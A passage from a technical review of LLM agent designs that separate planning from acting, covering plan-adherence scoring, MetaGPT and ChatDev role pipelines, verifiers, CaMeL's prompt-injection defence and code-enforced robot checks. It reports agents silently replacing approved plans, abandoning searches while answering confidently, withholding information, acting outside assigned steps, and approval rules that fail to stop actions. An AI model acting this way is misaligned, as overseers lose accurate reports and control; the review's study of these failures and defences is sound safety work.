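The predefined executor is the closest test of whether holding an agent to an ordered plan helps. With it, DeepSeek scored about 8 points higher on ALFWorld and 10 points lower on WebArena than when it read a plan in a ReAct loop. For Qwen3.6, the two setups differed by less than 3 points, except on SWE-bench, where the model scored 8 points higher with the predefined executor.

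Gemma gained much more, rising from 15.3% to 51.5% on ALFWorld and from 12.6% to 24.7% on SWE-bench. Without a plan, Gemma scored only 11.2% on ALFWorld, so it evidently performed poorly in the ReAct loop, and dividing the task into small steps may have helped more than putting those steps in the right order. The plan reminders that Liu and colleagues gave SWE-agent likewise raised success without improving most models' compliance.

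Search also has the advantage of several attempts, trying an average of 3.35 candidate plans per task. To see how much this mattered, Oota and colleagues ran the plain ReAct loop three times from a reset environment and had the same kind of judge pick the best run. On ALFWorld this raised DeepSeek from 44.0% to 52.6%, far below search's 91.8%. Even counting a task as solved if any of the three runs solved it gave only 60.0%, so extra attempts can't explain that gap. But on SWE-bench, the repeated ReAct loop slightly outperformed search for both models in the comparison (41.0% against 40.0% for DeepSeek, and 30.4% against 29.6% for Qwen3.6).

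This form of search relies on resetting the environment after each attempt, which is easy in a simulated kitchen or a copy of a code repository. A buyer of water filters couldn't use it, because an agent that tried three purchasing plans with real suppliers would place three orders before the judge picked the best plan.

The hierarchical executor works within a single environment and still reached 84% on ALFWorld, which is better evidence that structure helps. It also makes more model calls and uses more tokens than the simpler executors. Oota and colleagues point out that, for DeepSeek and Qwen3.6 on ALFWorld, search used fewer tokens than hierarchical execution and succeeded more often, so token use alone doesn't explain the results.

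### Choosing the kind of plan

The router's results are lower because the model has to choose the kind of plan, and it chooses badly. For DeepSeek on ALFWorld, the router reached 72.1%, almost 20 points less than using search every time. To test whether the model's choices were related to the individual tasks, Oota and colleagues shuffled the choices among the tasks 5,000 times, keeping the number of each kind of plan the same. For every model and benchmark in this test, the real choices did no better than expected from the shuffled ones.

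Choosing the right executor for each task may not gain much, either. With a perfect choice among the four executors on every ALFWorld task, DeepSeek would reach 95.3%, while running the search executor three times and counting any success gives 97.8%. On most of the other benchmarks, three attempts with the best single executor came within about two points of the perfect choice.

Even the router's results do not isolate the effect of enforcement, because the ReAct executor worked from a different mix of plans. In the ReAct condition, DeepSeek wrote sequential plans for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks (80%). The averages from the shuffling test imply that the router sent at most about 61% of tasks to the sequential executor. So part of the router's advantage over the ReAct loop comes from choosing stronger executors more often.

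### Plans that look good

A language model also scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, seeing only the goal, the available tools and the plan. DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 for both the ReAct loop and the sequential executor, but the loop succeeded in 48% of tasks and the executor in about 64%. Its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded in 91% of tasks. These figures come from fewer runs than those in the table above. Across individual tasks, plan scores were barely related to success. The strongest correlation in any setting was 0.181, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in success.

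Such a weak link has some innocent explanations. Most scores were close to the maximum, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. The planner for search writes only a short phrase for each candidate, so lower scores were expected. A sensible plan can also fail through bad luck, because nobody knows where the mug is when the plan is written.

A person approving a plan has roughly the same information as Gemma, the model that scored these plans. She may be a better judge, but much of what determines success isn't in the plan. Some developers described judging an agent's finished work by how good its plan seemed, and this result is another reason to doubt that habit.

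### Why 100% adherence says little about the first plan

The sequential executor had the highest plan adherence in the study. It completed 100% of its planned steps with all three models on ALFWorld and with both models tested on SWE-bench. With DeepSeek, however, it fixed only 39.5% of the SWE-bench issues.

The scoring rules explain how this can happen. The instructions for judging adherence say that if the agent has revised its plan, the revised version is the one that counts. That is reasonable if the question is whether the executor does what its current plan requires. But let $P_0$ be the plan that a person saw at the start, $P_T$ the plan as it stood at the end, including the steps already finished, and $D$ the set of steps carried out. The two scores

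$$\frac{|D \cap P_T|}{|P_T|} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{|D \cap P_0|}{|P_0|}$$

can be very different. Suppose the first plan has four steps. The agent completes one, the replanner replaces the other three with two new ones, and the agent completes both. The first score is 3/3 and the second is 1/4.

In the ALFWorld table, the numbers of planned and completed steps match to the third decimal for every model (both are 4.070 for DeepSeek), as one would expect if the count uses the final plan. The score can still fall below 100%, as it did on Mind2Web, where it was about 80% for DeepSeek and Qwen3.6.

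If Supplier B refuses and the replanner responds with an order from Supplier A, the executor can score 100% by placing that order. The buyer can't tell from the score whether she got what she approved without comparing the first plan with the last, and the study doesn't report how much they differed.

### The boundary in each executor

| Executor | Order: what is settled before acting | Authority: what the executor can still do | Disclosure: what records a change of course |
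|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with plan | The list of steps | Anything its tools permit, at any time | No revised plan |
| Predefined | The list of steps | Ignore a step or act outside it | No revised plan, only a one-sentence summary after each step |
| Sequential | The next step | Act outside the step, though its prompt doesn't invite this | A revised plan, if the replanner makes the change |
| Hierarchical | The broad phases; details follow when each phase begins | Ignore an action or choose another | New plans for each phase, and summaries from the workers |
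| Search | The candidate plans, but not the choice between them | Ignore the candidate plan | No revised plan, only a summary of each attempt |

Search reverses the usual order, since the system carries out all the candidate plans before it selects one. In the other routed executors, code limits the model's authority by preventing it from giving itself a later step or rewriting the list. But the model has the same tools at every step, so an executor meant to look up a price could also place an order if it had an ordering tool. When the executor ignores a step, it re-plans silently, and the departure might appear only in its summary. The hand-off log makes this worse if a supervisor mistakes it for a record of what the agent did.

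None of the executors has a human checkpoint. Adding one would be simple because the software already stops between steps to assign the next. *Osprey* (2025) describes a framework with such a checkpoint for safety-critical control systems, such as those of particle accelerators. The framework writes the complete plan before calling any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before execution.

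The predefined executor would suit such a pause best, because its whole list exists before the first action and no replanner changes it afterwards. It is also among the weaker performers for DeepSeek and Qwen3.6. The hierarchical and search executors did best for those models, but they would give a person less to approve at the start. The hierarchical executor would present a few broad phases, and the search executor would present several plans that the system would try before choosing between them.

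## Pipelines of researcher, planner, executor and verifier agents

The hierarchical executor of Oota and colleagues splits a plan among several agents by level of detail. Other designs split the work by role, such as researcher, planner or tester. Each agent has its own instructions and passes its results to the next. This looks like the four stages of automation with one agent per stage, but whether it separates deciding from acting depends on what the agents hand over and what each can do within its role.

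### One program through MetaGPT's five roles

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) simulated a software company with five roles, each played by a language model. They borrowed standard operating procedures, the written routines that specify what employees produce and who receives it. They worried that agents would distort information if they simply chatted, as in the game of telephone.

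Suppose a user asks for a two-player chess game that runs in the terminal. The table's second column lists what each role produces in MetaGPT, and the third gives an invented example of what that output might settle.

| Role | What it hands on | What it might settle for the chess game |
|---|---|---|
| Product Manager | Requirements document with user stories | Players take turns, and the game refuses illegal moves |
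| Architect | System design with files, data structures and interfaces | Separate files for pieces, board and game, and a function that makes a move |
| Project Manager | Task list | Pieces first, then the board, then the game |
| Engineer | Code, tested with unit tests it writes itself | How to check that nothing blocks a bishop's path |
| QA Engineer | Test cases and their results | Which moves to try |

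The roles exchange documents through a shared message pool. Each role subscribes to the kinds of document it needs and starts work only when all of them have arrived, so the Engineer writes no code until a design exists. A person could read the whole decision before the Engineer writes any code, which a ReAct loop doesn't allow.

The next role writes a new document and leaves the one it received unchanged, but the new document can still differ from the old one in many ways. In the chess project, the requirements might include refusing illegal moves, while the Architect designs a move function that has no way to report a refusal. The requirement stays on file, but the design omits it, and no document records the difference. This is silent re-planning at a handoff, and an Engineer that follows the design faithfully then builds a game that doesn't meet the requirements.

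MetaGPT might catch this, because when the Engineer's code fails, the Engineer compares it with the requirements and the design. But only an error triggers the comparison, and a program with a missing rule may run without errors.

*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) tested the code released with the MetaGPT paper and reported a problem with handoffs. Each role worked from the previous role's output instead of looking at the shared task environment, so files accumulated in the places the Architect had chosen at the start, even if the task expected them elsewhere.

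Hong and colleagues report that adding specialized roles helped. In a test on only two tasks, an Engineer working alone scored 1.0 on a four-point scale of how well the program ran, and people had to correct its code 10 times. With a Product Manager, Architect and Project Manager added, the score rose to 4.0, corrections fell to 2.5, and the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. Removing a role also removed its document, so the gain may have come from writing a specification before coding, which a single agent could also do.

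### Roles that converse in ChatDev

ChatDev also simulates a software company, but its roles talk to each other. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes how ChatDev divides a project into design, coding and testing phases, and each phase into smaller tasks. Two agents discuss each task, one giving instructions and the other assisting, until either ends the conversation with an agreed marker.

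The models therefore determine when a decision is finished. In some runs, the agent playing the chief product officer ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all of the user's constraints, and the next phase began as if the decision were complete. MetaGPT's code instead waits for a document, which may still be incomplete.

Conversation also has the advantage of letting agents ask for missing details, which ChatDev encourages the assisting agent to do before it answers. If the requirements don't say whether the chess game needs castling, ChatDev's programmer has a chance to ask. MetaGPT's Engineer can look up earlier documents but has no partner to question about them, which Hong and colleagues present as a gain in efficiency.

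In Hong and colleagues' own comparison on seven software tasks, MetaGPT scored 3.75 out of 4 for how well its programs ran, and ChatDev scored 2.25. Cemri and colleagues later compared the two on 100 programming tasks with GPT-4o and found that MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures of system design and of coordination between agents, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. They suggest that ChatDev had fewer verification failures because it has separate review and testing phases.

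However, the MetaGPT they studied may have been a smaller team than the one in the table. They say it has agents such as a Coder and a Verifier, and one of their published traces comes from a role called "SimpleCoder".

### A researcher that plans, acts and decides when to stop

Hong and colleagues write that every role in MetaGPT follows a ReAct-style loop. The Product Manager, for example, can search the web, so it may choose what to look up, read the results and decide what the product needs. That covers three of the four stages before the Architect receives anything.

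The nesting is easier to see in Open Deep Research, an agent from Hugging Face that answers difficult questions. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, analysed 117 of its traces. A manager agent writes a high-level plan and passes parts of it to a search agent. The search agent then:

1. surveys the facts it has and writes its own plan for the subtask;
2. makes up to four tool calls;
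3. updates its facts and its plan;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until it judges that it has enough, and returns a final answer to the manager.

A single step in the manager's plan can thus contain a complete planner–executor run. The search agent is named only for acquiring information, but it also analyses what it finds and decides where to look and when to stop.

These decisions can settle the outcome. Suppose a researcher agent must find the cheapest supplier of water filters. It checks two websites and returns Supplier B at €3.80, stopping before it finds a third supplier that sells the filter for €3.50. The planner then chooses Supplier B and a buyer can approve that choice, but the researcher largely determined it by ending the search. To judge the choice, the buyer needs to know which suppliers the researcher checked and why it stopped.

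In one of the published traces, the search agent's latest plan was to go through all the pages of a list of submissions and check candidate papers for the words "Yuri" and "certain". It gave its final answer without finishing the search or opening the pages of all the candidates, who included a Yuri Kuratov from its earlier search results. The manager received the answer as context for its next step. The search step was complete at the manager's level, and only the search agent's own record showed that it had abandoned its plan.

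Nested loops are now common in commercial products. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) found that the coding agents of four major providers share one architecture, a ReAct loop that delegates work to subagents. Developers who supervise these agents face the same problem as the manager if they see only what a subagent returns.

### Scoring each plan until the next one replaces it

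Jia and colleagues built a set of language-model judges that look for failures in an agent's goals, plans and actions. One of them, running on Claude Sonnet 4, scores plan adherence. It finds each plan in the trace and lists every departure from it until the next plan replaces it. For the search agent, this means comparing each plan with the four or fewer tool calls that follow it.

The judge gives the whole trace one score from 0 to 3. For a 3, the agent must have completed every step or justified any departure by something outside its control. A 0 means it skipped, reordered or replaced several steps without explaining why. This is stricter than the rule in Oota and colleagues' study, where only the latest version of the plan counts. If an agent skips a step and then writes a new plan without it, Jia and colleagues' judge should still record the skipped step.

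But like the score in Oota and colleagues' study, it doesn't show how much of the first plan remained. A separate judge for plan quality partly fills this gap by checking whether each new plan responds sensibly to whatever prompted it. In one trace, the agent wrote an "updated" plan identical to the one whose first two steps had just failed, which would have been grounds for a poor rating. So a new plan doesn't prove that the agent has reconsidered anything.

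The adherence judge's scores matched human scores on 86.4% of 59 test traces when the two middle scores were counted as one. Cohen's kappa was 0.77, more than twice that of Oota and colleagues' rule-based checker, though the tasks and scales differ. The judge is useful for ranking whole runs.

The judge is less reliable about individual errors. It found 58 of the 65 adherence errors that people had labelled, but people had labelled only 52% of the errors it flagged. Jia and colleagues noticed during their review that some of the other flags pointed to real errors the annotators had missed. Even so, a supervisor should probably treat the judge's flags as possible errors to check.

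The 281 labelled errors in the test traces also suggest that reading the plan in advance might catch only a small share of errors. Only 14 concerned the quality of a plan, while 65 concerned adherence to one. Annotators rated 52 of those 65 as high-impact. An error could belong to several categories, and the traces come from one agent, but most of LLMCompiler's failures also arose after planning.

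### Failures in 1,642 multi-agent runs

Cemri and colleagues studied a wider range of systems. They began with 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five systems that included MetaGPT and ChatDev. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading the traces and developing categories of failure from what they saw. Three annotators then labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88.

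That figure shows that people who had worked on the definitions together could apply them consistently. More impressively, human agreement was still 0.79 on two systems and two benchmarks that were not used to develop the categories.

The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven systems. OpenAI's o1 model labelled them using the 14 kinds of failure and some human examples, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77. The second column below gives each failure's share of all labelled failures, not the share of runs in which it occurred. The other columns count affected runs out of 100 with two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much weaker CodeLlama-7b.

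| Failure | Share of failures | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the role | 1.5% | 4 | 1 | 45 | 12 |
| Withholding information | 0.85% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% | 20 | 16 | 93 | 18 |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | 12 | 32 | 69 | 56 |

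Agents rarely disobeyed their roles, at least with the stronger models, but this doesn't show that the roles kept deciding and acting apart, because a single role can include both. ChatDev's prompt for the chief executive describes it as a decision-maker and also as "leader, manager, and executor", so an agent in that role could decide and act without disobeying. The results for CodeLlama also suggest that a role written in a prompt, like the plan in SWE-agent's prompt, constrains an agent only to the extent that the model follows instructions.

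Mismatches between reasoning and action are more worrying for a supervisor, who may rely on the reasoning to learn what the agent is about to do. They were the second most common failure overall, after needlessly repeating steps.

Withheld information was the rarest failure. One example comes from HyperAgent, a programming system in which a Planner sends requests to agents that search, edit and run code. While working on a bug in a plotting library, the Navigator, the agent that searches code, also worked out a possible fix, but it sent the Planner only the code it had found. Cemri and colleagues count this as both disobeying a role and withholding information. If the Navigator had kept to its role, it would not have worked out a fix, and the Planner would still have received only the code.

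They also report that withholding occurs almost exclusively in failed runs and call it one of the more "fatal" failures. In the data behind this claim, it occurred in 5.0% of failed ChatDev runs and 5.6% of failed MetaGPT runs. With 30 runs per system, each percentage corresponds to one run, so the claim has very little support.

The shares apply to agents that work under one orchestrator in a shared workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context. Some of the 14 failures, such as needlessly repeating steps, don't occur in that setting, while others, such as failing to ask for clarification, become more acute. Most of the traces also come from GPT-4o or earlier models, which are old by the standards of late 2026.

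### What the verifier sees, shares and can stop

Missing, incomplete and incorrect verification together made up 17.3% of the labelled failures. These failures often occurred in successful runs too, so a run can succeed without being properly checked. How much a verifier adds depends on what it compares the work with, how independent it is, and what happens when it reports a problem.

A verifier that sees only the finished program can check that it runs, but needs the requirements to check that it does what was asked. In the released version of MetaGPT, the QA Engineer starts work when the Engineer produces code. It could find the requirements in the message pool, but if it works only from the code, it will miss any requirement the code left out. ChatDev's reviewer and tester receive the user's request in their prompts. But Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers, though told to be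 thorough, made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. One chess program from ChatDev passed its reviews even though it didn't follow the rules of chess.

A MetaGPT trace shows how weak such tests can be. The chess program's method for finding legal moves covered only pawns, with a comment about adding the other pieces later. Each published test for the other pieces tries one move and passes if the program accepts it, so a program that accepted every move would pass them all. If the board was in the starting position, four of the five moves were illegal because pawns stood in the way.

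A verifier needs more than a separate role to be independent, and Ghanem's warning about shared models applies here. Sharing a context creates another risk, because the verifier may accept the executor's account of what happened without checking it. In the HyperAgent run, the Executor described its output as "just an example", but the Planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test as passed.

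Running code provides evidence that doesn't depend on another agent's account. In early versions of MetaGPT, reviews by language models overlooked errors, so Hong and colleagues made the Engineer agent write and run tests. Accuracy rose by 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points on two coding benchmarks, and human corrections on the larger software tasks fell from 2.25 to 0.83 per project. But because the Engineer writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same mistake, such as a wrong rule for how a bishop moves in a chess program, and the program will still pass.

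Cemri and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on whether a separate verifier is worth having. They used a single model in all the roles to solve 200 mathematics problems.

| Setup | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair of agents | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Same pair, with instructions to verify the answer | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Solver, coder and separate verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

Only the separate verifier could end the conversation, and it read both proposed solutions first. It still did no better than the instruction to verify, and with GPT-4 its small advantage over the original setup wasn't statistically significant. This fits the concern about shared models and contexts, although the three-agent setup also changed how the agents solved the problems. A verifier that used a different model or hadn't read the discussion might do better.

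The power to stop a run may matter more in programming. In the original ChatDev, a run ended once it had gone through its phases. Cemri and colleagues changed it to continue until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the reviews had been satisfied, up to a maximum number of rounds. The number of successful programs rose from 8 to 13 out of 32 (25.0% to 40.6%). Elsewhere they attribute the same gain to a new check of the program against the overall goal of the task. If the change included both, we can't tell how much each contributed.

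Even then, the verifier did not have a complete veto, because the run would end at the maximum number of rounds even without its approval. MetaGPT's Engineer likewise stops after three failed retries. A limit is reasonable for code that a person will inspect anyway, but it is dangerous if the next step is a purchase, unless reaching the limit also cancels the purchase.

Controlling the end of a run is also different from controlling an action. A verifier that reads the order confirmation runs too late to stop the order, like ReWOO's Solver, which runs after the tool calls. Weber describes guardrail agents, which check other agents' inputs and outputs against rules and can block or change an action. They can intervene before an action happens, but they may not have the plan. A guardrail with a €100 spending limit would allow an €82 order of 20 filters from Supplier A, even if the buyer had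 approved only Supplier B.

Checking each handoff separately can miss an error that builds up along the chain. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. In the chess project, the task list matches the design and the code matches the task list, but the game accepts illegal moves. A verifier would find this error only by comparing the finished game with the original requirements.

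Later agents may also accept an early mistake without checking it. In a forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the pipeline produced a confident estimate anyway.

### The four tests at the handoffs

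| Test | MetaGPT | ChatDev | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order: is the decision complete before the action? | Requirements, design and task list come before the code, though the Engineer settles the details | Each phase follows a discussion, which either agent can end too early | The manager's step is, but the search agent decides how to carry it out as it goes |
| Authority: can the next role go beyond what it receives? | Yes, by leaving out or reinterpreting a requirement | Yes, and it can also end the discussion | Yes, the search agent can choose its sources, drop its plan and stop |
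| Disclosure: does a change produce a revised plan? | It produces a new document, which doesn't say what has changed | The conversation may show it, but it needn't lead to a revised plan | Often, but the search agent can also abandon a plan without writing another |

None of the three workflows, as their papers describe them, waits for a person. MetaGPT would be the easiest to change, because a developer could add a human checkpoint between the task list and the first line of code. The reviewer could compare three documents and notice if the design had dropped a requirement. This would take much longer than reading a short list of steps, and any later change to the design would need approval again. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, goes further and includes the user in both planning and carrying out the task.

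According to Weber, some workflow products pause for inspection on every run, and others only when a decision is critical or the system's confidence is low. The second option reduces approval fatigue but relies on the system to recognise which decisions are critical. A search agent that abandons its plan and returns a confident answer might never trigger the pause.

A checkpoint between roles also does not stop an agent from acting within its own role. If the researcher has access to an order form, it can buy the filters before the planner has written anything for the buyer to approve. Restricting the researcher's tool permissions would prevent that purchase.

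## Stages enforced by code and tool permissions

Ordinary code can limit what an executor can do at each stage. A simple example is taking the order form away from a researcher agent. The model can still output any action, but the code blocks actions that belong to another stage. Some designs limit only which tools are available, while others check every call and where its inputs came from.

### AnalysisAgent's four stages

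In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) asked agents to install a code analysis tool, such as a bug finder, and run it on an open-source project. Agents that ordered their own work often got the order wrong. Mini-SWE-Agent mixed installing packages with attempts to analyse the program curl, and lost 17 of its 25 iterations to installations that blocked each other. The tool did produce three valid warnings, but the agent then misread a leftover status message and concluded that the environment had failed.

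To prevent this, Bouzenia and colleagues built AnalysisAgent, which works through four stages in a fixed order.

| Stage | What the agent does | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Container setup | Writes the files that define an isolated environment, called a container | The container responds to a command, and code starts the next stage |
| Tool setup | Installs the analysis tool and tries it out | The agent declares the stage complete after a successful trial |
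| Project setup | Builds the project and prepares the files the tool needs | The agent declares the stage complete after checking that the files exist |
| Analysis | Runs the tool on the project and saves the results | The agent declares the task complete, and a language-model judge accepts the evidence |

In the first stage, the code permits only reading and writing files. The restrictions are much looser from the second stage on, when the agent has a terminal and can run analysis tools as well as install them. The code still rejects a few actions, such as stopping the container, but the agent stays within its stage mostly by following its instructions. It also decides when the second and third stages are complete.

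The final judge receives summaries of each stage, recent output and the locations of the result files, but not the agent's reasoning. This makes it less likely to accept the agent's own account of what happened, as the Planner did in the HyperAgent run. The judge compares the output with an example based on the tool's documentation. If it rejects the evidence, it gives a reason and the agent continues. The judge can still be wrong. With GPT-5 nano, a small model, it accepted the work in 77% of runs on average, but a manual check of one set of runs confirmed only 54%.

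The table shows success rates after manual checks on 35 combinations of tool and project.

| Agent | Average over four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent, which writes complete scripts in advance | 10% | 23% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 37% | 63% |
| ExecutionAgent, built to set up and test projects | 57% | 77% |
| AnalysisAgent | 79% | 94% |

AnalysisAgent differs from the other agents in more than its stages, so Bouzenia and colleagues also removed its features one at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.2. Without stages, it solved 21 tasks instead of 31, and the average cost per task rose from $0.34 to $0.45. Removing the stages also removed the instructions for each one, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the limits enforced by code. The missing instructions probably explain a good part of the drop, since only the first stage has a strict list of permitted actions. Giving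 the agent full tool output instead of shortened logs reduced the number of solved tasks even further, to 18.

Removing the judge reduced the total to 24. A judge from a different model family did slightly worse than one running on the agent's own model (28 tasks against 31). With one run per version, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that hiding the agent's reasoning from a verifier may matter more than using a different model.

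### An email sent through CaMeL

CaMeL controls individual calls as well as stages. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), to protect agents from instructions hidden in the material they read. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of the design, describe its parts:

- The privileged model is the planner. It reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the emails, web pages or other data that the tools return.
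- The quarantined model reads that data and extracts what the program needs from it. It can't call tools.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It also records where each value came from and who may read it.

Suppose a buyer asks the system to find Supplier A's sales address in her inbox and send an order for 20 water filters. The planner might write this program, adapted from an example by Nikolaou and colleagues:

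```
messages = read_inbox("Supplier A")
address  = ask_reader("Find the sales address",
                      messages, EmailAddress)
send_email(address, "Please send us 20 water filters.")
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the messages where the planner can't see them. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the messages and returns a value of type EmailAddress. The quarantined model can't send anything or add a line to the program, whatever the messages contain. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the inbox through the quarantined model.

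Before it sends the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the call, its inputs and their labels. The policy either allows the call or denies it and gives a reason. A policy that requires the recipient's address to come from the user denies this call, because the address came from the inbox. The buyer then has to type the address herself, even though the order was reasonable. With no policy, the email goes to whatever address the quarantined model found.

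ReWOO doesn't record where its placeholder values came from, so a policy of this kind could not have stopped the email to LeCun.

### What tool results can still change

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the property that CaMeL provides, called control-flow integrity. The agent may only follow a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools. In symbols, let $u$ be that trusted information and $o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}$ the tool results so far. The next call is

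$$a_t = P_u(o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}),$$

where $P_u$ is the program, complete before any result exists.

The results still appear in the formula because they can supply a call's inputs, as the address did. They can also select a branch. If a program orders from the cheaper of two suppliers, it contains both possible orders, and the prices determine which one it places. If the quarantined model misreads a price, the program can order from the wrong supplier even though it runs exactly as written. Control-flow integrity limits which actions are possible, but it doesn't ensure that the system picks the right one.

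The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to systems with several agents. Suppose an orchestrator summarizes the supplier's messages and includes the summary in its instruction to a purchasing agent. The purchasing agent treats the whole instruction as its user's request, so its planner writes a program based partly on the supplier's messages. Each agent follows its own program, but the messages have influenced what the purchasing agent's program contains.

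Peters-Gill and colleagues solve this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the receiving planner can't see the data. Under this restriction, a researcher agent in the role pipelines discussed earlier could pass its findings to a purchasing agent as data, but the findings couldn't shape the purchasing agent's program.

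### Tasks lost to CaMeL's restrictions

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents, but more recent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered task completion. They used 112 tasks in which an orchestrator delegates work to four specialized agents. When every agent ran CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Adding the separate data channel lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 for those two.

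These tests used no policies, so they don't account for tasks that a policy would have blocked. Peters-Gill and colleagues also added the exact output format to every tool description, because the planner has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing any of it.

Two other papers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the tasks. CaMeL and their extension both blocked another 17, although none of the tasks contained hidden instructions. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 tasks and SecureClaw completed 59. That comparison deserves some caution because SecureClaw is the paper's own competing system.

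How much these restrictions reduce task completion depends on the planner, the policies and the tasks, so no single figure applies. The reduction seems smaller with stronger planners. Blocking a task may be the right outcome if the alternative is an email to the wrong address, but the buyer still has to do the task herself.

### Tools for one step at a time

CaMeL needs a planner that writes programs and an interpreter that tracks every value. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* recommends giving the executor only the tools its current step requires, a simpler restriction that also works when the executor is a language model. In its example, a plan calculates a total and then emails the result. During the calculation, the executor has a calculator but no access to email. The planner may need no tools.

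The guide's rule would close one of the gaps in LangChain's 2023 agent, whose executor could place an order while it was supposed to be looking up a price. The order tool would become available only at the last step. But tool permissions usually allow more than the plan requires, because they can be no finer than the tools themselves. A web browser can read a price and also submit a form, so a developer would have to replace it with a tool that only reads pages. At the last step, the executor would get the order tool with all its options, so it could buy 25 filters when the plan is to buy 20.

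The guide also suggests a Verifier that reviews the plan before execution. The Verifier can be a person, a language model or a fixed set of rules. If it is a language model, it should use a different prompt from the planner or be a different model.

CaMeLoT does this review with code. It converts the planner's program into a map of the paths that a run could take, and checks the map against rules about their order. One rule concerns isolating a computer, which means cutting it off from the network after a security alert:

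$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{isolate computer} \Rightarrow \text{approval requested}).$$

Here $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", so wherever the program isolates a computer, it must already have requested approval. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path to the planner, which can repair the program before any tool runs.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested the checker on seven unsafe versions of a plan for handling a security alert. It caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose mostly rules that CaMeL cannot enforce, so the comparison mainly confirms that the checker works as intended. Some facts, such as who can currently read a shared file, are unavailable before a run, so the checker could take over only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo.

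The approval rule checks only whether the program has *requested* approval, which weakens human oversight. In the published safe plan, the program requests approval and then isolates the computer on the next line without using the answer. Unless the request itself makes the program wait for a yes, the program can isolate the computer after the person refuses and still satisfy the rule. A developer who wants the person to be able to stop the action has to make it depend on the answer.

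### Code that alone can move a robot

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, apply the same separation to robots, whose actions may be impossible to undo. In one of their simulated missions, a drone searches for an injured person, and a ground vehicle then drives to the position it reports. A language model writes the plan but can't command either robot. Only the Robot Orchestrator, which is ordinary code, can dispatch an action. Before each one, it checks that:

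- the robot has the skill that the plan calls for;
- the inputs are valid and match what the user asked for;
- the action is the next one that the workflow allows;
- the robot is available and in a suitable state;
- any value that an earlier step had to supply has arrived.

The plan sends the vehicle to "victim", a name that has no position until the drone finds someone. If the drone reports no valid position, the code will not send the vehicle.

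The experiment tested the effect of the planner's information separately from the effect of checks enforced in code. It covered 20 missions, eight of them with deliberate faults, such as an unavailable robot or a destination outside the permitted area. Giving the planner a list of the robots' skills raised the share of steps with real skills and valid inputs from 51% to 96%. Even so, 23% of steps were invalid and were sent to the robots. Adding the workflow rules to the prompt didn't change that figure. With the same prompt and the checks switched on, no invalid steps were sent.

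Liu and colleagues repeated the test on stand-ins for a humanoid and a four-legged robot, running identical plans with and without the checks. The checks reduced invalid dispatches from 9 of 35 steps to none. This is better evidence for enforcement than AnalysisAgent's results, because nothing else differed between the two conditions. However, the faults were of the kinds that the checks cover, and a robot can still fail at an action the checks allow, such as picking up a cube.

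The code compares inputs with the user's own words so that the orchestrator refuses the planner's substitutions. In one request, the user asked for a red cube to go to the "rooftop helipad", which wasn't among the locations the system knew. With less information, the planner kept the impossible destination, which code could easily reject. When it had the full list of locations, it substituted "dropoff", which was valid but not what the user had asked for. Plan-and-Act's Planner made a similar change when it replaced a library at CMU with one near the campus.

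If a buyer had named Supplier B, a similar check would protect her from an order to Supplier A. It would help less if she had asked for "the cheaper supplier", because that request contains no name to compare with the order.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

One objection to all of these designs is that many tasks can't have fixed steps, as Supplier B's refusal and Plan-and-Act's web tasks showed.

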